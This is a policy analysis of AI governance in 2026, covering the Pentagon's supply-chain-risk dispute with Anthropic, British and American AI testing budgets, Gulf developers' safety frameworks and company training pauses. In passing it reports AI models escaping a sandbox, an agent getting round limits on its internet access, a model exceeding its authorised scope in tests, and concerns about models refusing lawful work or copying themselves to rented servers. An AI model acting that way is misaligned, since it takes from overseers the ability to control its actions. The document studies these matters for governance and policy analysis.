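The department's dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, was about acceptable risk. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since November 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version with different safeguards from the civilian one, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Anthropic's usage policy ruled out some uses that the company considered harmful or thought its models weren't ready for.

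The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic said Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the department said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

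Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mainly about misuse. Its objection to autonomous weapons is also that Claude might misidentify a target when nobody could stop it. That is closer to losing control, but it is a claim about Claude's reliability in a particular job, which Anthropic could make without believing that Claude would turn against its operators.

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth publicly ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts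 worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed to a contradiction, because the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The department may simply have needed time to find a replacement, but a military would be unlikely to rely for half a year on a supplier it believed to be a saboteur.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws.

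| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | The judge temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | The judges refused to suspend the label under the second law |
| 27 August | California district court | The judge set aside the label under the first law |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | The judges upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one |
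| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The courts differed mainly about motive. The California judge held that the first law applies only to a supplier with bad intentions, and found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to block authorised national security work.

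Their two main pieces of evidence were that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also requires malicious intent.

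Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from former national security officials including former CIA director Leon Panetta (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile the department can keep removing Claude from its work, though the September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it.

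The department feared that a model would refuse a lawful order in battle, and it would rather risk some malfunctions than allow that. Anthropic was more willing to risk refusals because it feared that a model would carry out an order it couldn't handle reliably. Both wanted control over Claude, but they were arguing about which people should set its limits, so we can infer little about what either would do if Claude began to ignore everybody.

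The ruling could still affect that danger indirectly. A developer might train a model to refuse to disable its own monitoring, even when an authorised user asks. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes and stolen passwords, but it is also a restriction built in by the supplier. If good intentions don't excuse such restrictions, a cautious supplier may remove useful refusals along with the ones the military dislikes. The department could prevent this by listing the refusals it wants to keep.

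### Why the Pentagon is in a hurry

Delay can also kill soldiers. Drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If an army spends an extra year testing its defences against drones, it may lose soldiers whom a flawed defence would have saved.

This argument works when delay would lead to more deaths than further testing would prevent. Suppose a device that shoots down drones would save two soldiers a week. Ten more weeks of testing would mean 20 more deaths. If the tests had a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, they would save five lives on average, so the army should deploy the device now. With the same 5% chance, the extra testing would be worthwhile only if the fault would kill more than 400 people.

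A faulty anti-drone gun will probably not kill 400 people before someone turns it off. An AI agent running in thousands of offices, with access to military networks, might do far more damage, and every copy would have the same fault. Hegseth's preference for speed is therefore much easier to defend for the gun than for the agent. The army could also partly avoid the choice between speed and testing by using a few guns where the danger is greatest while engineers continue to test them.

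The department's supporters also see uncertainty in relying on any supplier that can refuse some uses of its product. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judge gave this problem too little weight. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but says a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure whether a vital tool will work. Commanders do have to plan around what their equipment will do, and an unexpected refusal can be as dangerous as a misfire.

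Commanders don't want weapons that behave unpredictably, because an officer who sends armed drones ahead of her own infantry needs to know where they will fire. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so military experience doesn't always lead people to the department's position. The military also imposed Directive 3000.09 on itself more than a decade before the current AI race, when no law required it to.

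Whether this professional caution lasts may depend on who does the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots to all the services. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the department wants a path to the new command by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines. A parallel Senate proposal would let such a command run its own operational tests. Its testers would know what soldiers need from a weapon, but they would report to a commander whose job is to get autonomous weapons into use.

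## What do other state backers of AI pay for and require?

Outside the armed forces, a few governments pay people to find out how advanced AI might go wrong. Britain's testing body has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, although the United States has far more leading AI companies to test. Abu Dhabi owns AI developers and buys shares in American ones, but little of what it asks of them is public.

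### Britain pays for alignment

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their public release and advises officials on the risks. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to stop a release. AISI also reports more than £15 million in research grants.

The UK's Alignment Project is unusually direct evidence of concern about loss of control, because it pays for alignment research. In February 2026 it had over £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to the UK government. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of this, and Microsoft and others contributed too, so the total overstates what British taxpayers spend. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the grants went to eight countries and that AISI expected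 a second round later in the year.

British ministers also present safety as a route to growth. When AISI opened a £5 million fund in March 2025 for research on misuse and on failures in critical systems, the UK government argued that greater public confidence would lead more businesses to adopt AI. Ministers could support such a fund because they fear losing control of AI or only because they want to sell more of it.

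The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a second British funder, backs riskier ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, launched with £59 million, set out to develop a "gatekeeper" that would check another AI system's plans before they took effect. For example, if an AI system balanced the electricity grid, engineers would write down what must never happen, such as a hospital losing power for more than a minute, and build a mathematical model of the grid. The gatekeeper would let a plan through only if it could prove that the plan stayed within those limits in the model.

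Such a proof would hold even if the system behind the plan were misaligned, whereas the results of an ordinary test might not. But the proof would be only as reliable as the engineers' model of the grid. If they forgot that the hospital's backup generator shares a cable with its main supply, the gatekeeper could approve a plan that cut off both. The method also suits a grid better than a general-purpose agent, since nobody knows how to write down everything an agent with internet access must never do.

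Parliament can at least see how ARIA spends its money, because the law that created the agency in 2022 requires it to present accounts. The most recent are in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

### The American testing centre

America's civilian AI testing body is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

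CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, and others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money.

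Partners still publish some of the centre's work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. The test covers what a model could help a person do, so it would not show whether the model obeys its operators.

For 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research but at most $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. For 2027, the administration wants to raise the centre's budget to $28 million, from $11 million by NIST's own count. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration would also cut NIST's overall budget by more than a quarter, even excluding projects that members of Congress had added.

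The agency is willing to shrink its other programmes to more than double this one, but its request justifies the money by America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The agency plans to test for cyberattack and for chemical and biological threats, and to study Chinese models and AI progress. Loss of control isn't on the list, although the cyber tests would help with it, since a model that can break into a company's network may also be able to break out of a laboratory's.

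In June a US House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate draft would authorise $100 million a year until 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

### What American officials can demand

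A developer can still refuse to let the US government test a new model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under his order, the scheme creates no licensing requirement. The White House finalised the terms in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So outsiders can't tell whether the tests cover loss of control.

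A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the process. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let a dangerous model through.

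The reviewers would check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model that resisted shutdown might still pass if it couldn't help with any of these. The bill is evidence that some politicians would accept delays to American AI for safety, but mostly to prevent people from misusing it.

The Trump administration relies on voluntary promises from companies. Those that signed an accord with Trump in September agreed to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

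### How much of the money goes to safety?

The British and American testing budgets look different again beside what each country spends on AI in general.

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | About $80 million a year | Testing and research on AI risks |
| Alignment Project (Britain) | Over £27 million in total, partly from companies | Research on making AI act as intended |
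| UK Research and Innovation, AI funding (Britain) | £1.6 billion over four years | AI research and its uses |
| CAISSI (United States) | About $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
| Genesis Mission (United States) | Over $5 billion pledged by agencies | AI for scientific research |

UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, says AI is its biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030, at £1.6 billion. That is £400 million a year, while AISI gets roughly £60 million, about 15% as much. American federal AI contracts and grants averaged $1.7 billion a year between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and CAISI's budget is about 0.6% of that.

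These percentages are rough, because UKRI has more AI money spread through its other programmes and Britain also pays for public computing. But even if the true British total were five times as large, AISI's budget would still equal about 3% of it, five times the American share. A bigger problem is that most American AI contract money is military, and the Pentagon pays for its own tests, some of them secret. CAISI's budget shows how little the United States spends on civilian testing, but not how much the whole government spends on keeping AI under control.

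Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. UKRI's plans include explainable AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions, which could help an operator notice that a model is misbehaving but could also help a company sell the model.

### Abu Dhabi's developers

The Gulf states are a useful test of whether government ownership makes developers more careful. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has close ties to the emirate's ruling family and funding from its state fund, Mubadala. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, develops the Falcon models. MGX, a state-backed investment fund, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI.

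G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute both promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. G42 published its framework in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty companies that made this promise had published one by December 2025. The institute isn't among the twelve, and neither are several private companies. Two developers under the same government behaved differently, so Abu Dhabi's ownership alone can't explain what either did.

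G42's framework compares well with those of private companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The scorers disclose that they worked for SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. They scored only what companies promise, not whether the promises are good or kept.

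G42 has described who will discuss a dangerous model more clearly than what would make the company stop working on it. It scored 90% for having a committee of managers that deals with risk and 90% for using outside auditors, but 0% for board oversight. It scored 25% for its policy on halting development when its safeguards fall short, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%.

G42 has promised very little on loss of control. Its published summary sets thresholds for biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and a model that crosses one must have stronger safeguards. The summary lists "autonomous operation" only as a potential future addition. A G42 model that learned to copy itself to rented servers, but was no help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, might not cross any threshold. G42 does plan to monitor riskier models for unusual behaviour, which could catch the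 copying, but only if the model already required that level of monitoring for another reason.

Private companies don't necessarily do better. Cohere, a private Canadian company, explicitly leaves autonomy and self-replication out of its framework because it considers the research on them immature. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks replication and attempts to undermine safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" at all twelve companies they studied. The companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

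### What a state investor could ask for

It isn't publicly known whether MGX or any other Gulf state fund has attached safety conditions to its shares in American AI companies. Investors often put special terms in private letters that only they and the company see. A fund could, for example, have privately negotiated the right to be told within 24 hours if any model escaped a test environment.

Abu Dhabi's fund might also have asked for a condition and failed to get it. A fund that owns 2% of a company has little bargaining power when other investors are eager to buy in. American officials might also object if a foreign government gained the power to delay an American model. The lack of a known condition is therefore weak evidence about what Abu Dhabi wants. A Gulf state has more freedom with the developers it owns, so G42's thin promises on autonomous systems are better evidence of Abu Dhabi's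 priorities.

### Would Washington buy a say in AI safety?

President Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the US government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay its returns to American households, though the details were still changing (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

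No other laboratory had indicated that it would join Altman's plan for leading companies to give up 5%, according to Tom's Hardware. A person familiar with the matter said in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. When *Time* asked Trump again about government stakes in the autumn, he said "I might", as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. In early December the government was not publicly known to hold shares in any frontier AI laboratory. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* adds that Trump has considered a stake in the chip designer Nvidia but worries about the legal problems.

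Profit seems to be the main motive. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes Trump as having "a dealmaker's eye for profit". Past deals also show how little control a stake can bring. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, though its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions. An official who wanted the power to stop a dangerous training run would ask for something like the golden share, but no known version of the 5% plan includes one. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give a public fund 50% of the voting shares in American AI companies, and with them real power over the companies, but his office has promoted it with the promise of a $1,000 annual dividend for every American.

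Owning a share could even make a government less cautious. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that a government with money in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue the company in a crisis and to go easy on safety rules before one. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company has been seeking. If a regulator delayed a new model by three months and the shares fell by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper, 700 times CAISI's yearly budget.

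The $70 billion could also give officials a reason to be cautious, because an accident that ruined the company would wipe it all out. Which effect is stronger would depend on how likely officials thought such an accident was. However, they would see the cost of a delay immediately, while the accounts would never show a disaster that the delay prevented.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's largest known civilian AI programme. Led by the Energy Department, it aims to speed up scientific research with AI, partly by giving scientists a shared computing platform. A year after its launch, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

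Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027. In November the department was still running on the previous year's budget. Some of the $5 billion may be money that agencies would have spent on research anyway. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that when the White House announced the pledge in July, its science adviser was also telling Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

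The government relies on the leading AI companies for Genesis's models and much of its computing, so it is still mainly a buyer. It isn't using Genesis to build a rival to those companies' models, though people sometimes compare the program to the Manhattan Project. Genesis's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research. An AI agent that runs chemistry experiments overnight would serve that goal, and its operators would need a reliable way to stop it. Part of the Energy Department's work concerns nuclear weapons, and Trump's June order for "steerable, and controllable" AI presumably applies there. In ordinary laboratories, the safeguards may depend on each laboratory's own rules, which were mostly written for people and equipment.

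### Why do some governments pay for safety?

Whether a state is a democracy explains these differences poorly. Britain and the United States are both democracies, yet Britain spends eight times as much on its civilian testing body. Abu Dhabi is an autocracy, and one of its companies published a framework that outscored most private companies' frameworks. China, also an autocracy, pays for some research on AI self-replication and deception.

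Britain's lack of a national AI champion is a more plausible explanation. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. If AISI's tests delayed a model by a month, most of the lost profit would be American, while an escaped model could damage British networks as easily as anyone else's. Testing also gives British officials an early look at systems their country can't build. The United States has more to lose from a delay and spends less. But the United Arab Emirates has no leading frontier developer either, and its best-known AI investments have been in shares, data centres and its own models rather than a testing institute. A government without a champion has less profit to lose by funding safety work, but it may prefer to spend its money on trying to get one.

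The agency in charge and the politicians who direct it seem to have the most influence on what the money buys. CAISI began under President Biden as a body to which companies voluntarily gave details of their models for safety purposes. Under Trump, it has the same parent agency and many of the same companies to test, but officials now request money in the name of dominance and list Chinese models among its targets. The form of government and the country's lead in AI hardly changed in that time, so neither can explain the new purpose.

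Britain could one day provide a cleaner test of the other explanation. If it bought a large stake in a frontier developer and then let AISI's budget shrink, that would suggest its caution had depended on having little to lose.

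## Who gave up more for safety in 2026, companies or governments?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training of their most capable models. Their chief executives also asked for the industry to slow down, which companies can't force one another to do. Neither President Trump nor the Chinese government agreed. On this evidence the companies gave up more for safety, but most of their delays were short, and fear of losing control was only one of several reasons for them.

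### OpenAI stops twice

In August OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for completed tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped this training for two weeks on models close to deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

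In September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. This time OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The company later said that doing so had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to a Turkish report, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. At the start of December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. A ten-week pause would probably have been the largest sacrifice either company made that year, while a ten-day pause would have been a nuisance.

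OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The clearest sign of concern would be a company withholding a finished product because it might not follow instructions, and this decision came closer to that than any other in 2026. OpenAI could still sell the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue from an upgrade.

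Both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. A company in that position has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers as well as another accident, and a pause helps with all of them.

### Anthropic waits until January

Anthropic made similar cuts after less serious incidents of its own. It said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

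On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, which moved the start of pre-training for the company's next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted this delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment.

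Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and plans to extend the delay if the improvements aren't good enough by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

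It is hard to say how much of this was about losing control. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic attributed the delay to protecting the weights from theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). In his essay, Amodei gave alignment as another reason. Better protection for the weights might also stop a misaligned model from copying itself to another server, but most companies would want it even if they trusted their models completely. Anthropic also postponed some launches because, according to Amodei, its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough (Entrepreneur, *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*).

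One smaller measure is entirely about keeping control of AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor because it slows the cycle and gives people time to study each new model.

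The 14-day wait reduces the amount of research done by only about 4%, as roughly estimated here. Suppose each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the last one did, and its successor arrives after 180 days. Without a wait, they would do 360 days' work at the old speed. With the wait, they would do 346. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would reduce the amount of research done by 17% to 25%.

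| Step in 2026 | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | A model's escape from a sandbox |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training tasks (August) | Several weeks | Incidents during cybersecurity tests |
| OpenAI pauses other work on its most capable models (September) | End date unclear | An agent's unauthorised internet access |
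| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Open-ended | A model that exceeded its authority in tests |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training (November) | At least six weeks | Theft of weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic holds back some releases (November) | Until safeguards improve | Misuse |
| Anthropic delays the use of new models in capability research (November) | 14 days per model | AI that improves itself without people |

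### What is six weeks worth?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on his essay, quotes this claim. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and a company with a one-month lead would end up two weeks behind.

The six-week delay, less than an eighth of a year, is short by another of Amodei's own standards. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

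Anthropic had made a longer sacrifice earlier in 2026, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post). Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public, which suggests it was thinking mainly about what people might do with the model.

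These delays also hurt Anthropic less than they would have hurt a poorer company. Anthropic had about $250 billion available after its listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. A start-up with only two months of money left might not survive a six-week delay.

### A promise withdrawn

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

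The old promise did not restrict Anthropic as long as its safeguards kept up with its models. Dropping the promise suggests that Anthropic thought it might soon have to stop, and did not want to stop while competitors carried on. Stopping does little good if a rival is about to take the same risk, but Anthropic's willingness to stop now depends partly on its position in the race, much as a state's does.

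*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If Anthropic believes this, it will find a long wait between models very expensive.

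A prospectus has to attract investors, so it may well understate how much money a company would give up. Amodei's essays, which also have to attract idealistic staff, may overstate it. The delay in pre-training shows that Anthropic will slow down somewhat on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) also accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

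Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from 2024 to 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes compromises on safety easier to justify, and he was disturbed by how strong a case seemed to be needed for any decision that risked falling behind. An American general could reason the same way about China.

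### Reasons to look careful

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. They rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches admits that the essay may have had little to do with the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The shares had fallen below their offer price within days of the listing, so investors didn't reward everything the company did.

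Verification is a more serious problem. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Tech Trenches still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The 14-day wait has no such backing, and Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research.

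OpenAI had another possible motive for a pause in September, when it was short of computing power. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan around the time Altman was discussing a joint pause with his staff. A pause in training can free computers for paying customers. Altman's stated reason combined safety with reputation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that putting more effort into safety would require sacrifices, but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

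Other companies gave up less, so two companies account for most of what companies gave up for safety in 2026. Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, Common Dreams reports.

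### An appeal for a slower pace

Over the summer, employees of American AI laboratories called for "pacing the frontier". Amodei used the phrase as the title of an essay on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. By 2026, he argued, they could learn a great deal from models about how AI goes wrong, but the models were also speeding up AI research, so time to study them was running out.

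Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

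Companies can let evaluators in without anyone's permission, but they may break competition law if they agree with each other to slow down. Amodei therefore wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. A waiver would cost the Treasury nothing, but it would make collusion easier, and officials could reasonably fear that companies would use safety talks to keep prices high.

In November Amodei (2026) asked for much more, calling for a federal law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News's summary of his proposal, companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. An authority could stop them from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A few hours later, Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable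 superintelligence becomes relative to people, but suggested no body to enforce them.

If Congress passed Amodei's law, Anthropic would lose the final say over its own training runs. But Trump had already made clear that he opposed such restrictions, so Anthropic gave up little by asking for the law. The law could also help the company, since new competitors would face the same rules with far less money. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, accused the big laboratories of trying to write rules that keep others out.

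Anthropic had also been promoting a weaker bill in private. Politico obtained a draft in October that would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. An Anthropic official said two days later that the company would revise that part, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

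### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the September appeal within two days. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A headline in The Straits Times described him as brushing off "AI doomsaying" to guard America's lead over China.

Whether a slowdown would endanger that lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or American export controls held it back. A president who thinks loss of control unlikely and defeat by China disastrous would therefore have a consistent reason to refuse. Amodei shares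 some of this fear, and opposes a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal monitoring and outside auditors, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan, so the administration accepted something close to the plan's easiest part. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

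The government gave up almost nothing in the accord, and the auditing terms don't require anyone to slow down. If an auditor finds that a model sometimes ignores an order to stop, the company can still release it. The government could have made a concession, such as letting its AI suppliers deliver new models later than the 30 days the Pentagon wants. Instead, it was in court defending its punishment of Anthropic for restricting how the military could use Claude.

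### Beijing's answer

The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied in mid-September that China would keep developing AI openly and inclusively for everyone's benefit. The Russian technology site iXBT took this to mean that Beijing saw no reason for a pause. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic. The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, and a slowdown on those terms could have preserved America's lead.

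*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports the responses of two prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. One of them, Gao Wen, directs Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory and is a member of a national advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it because of one concern or another.

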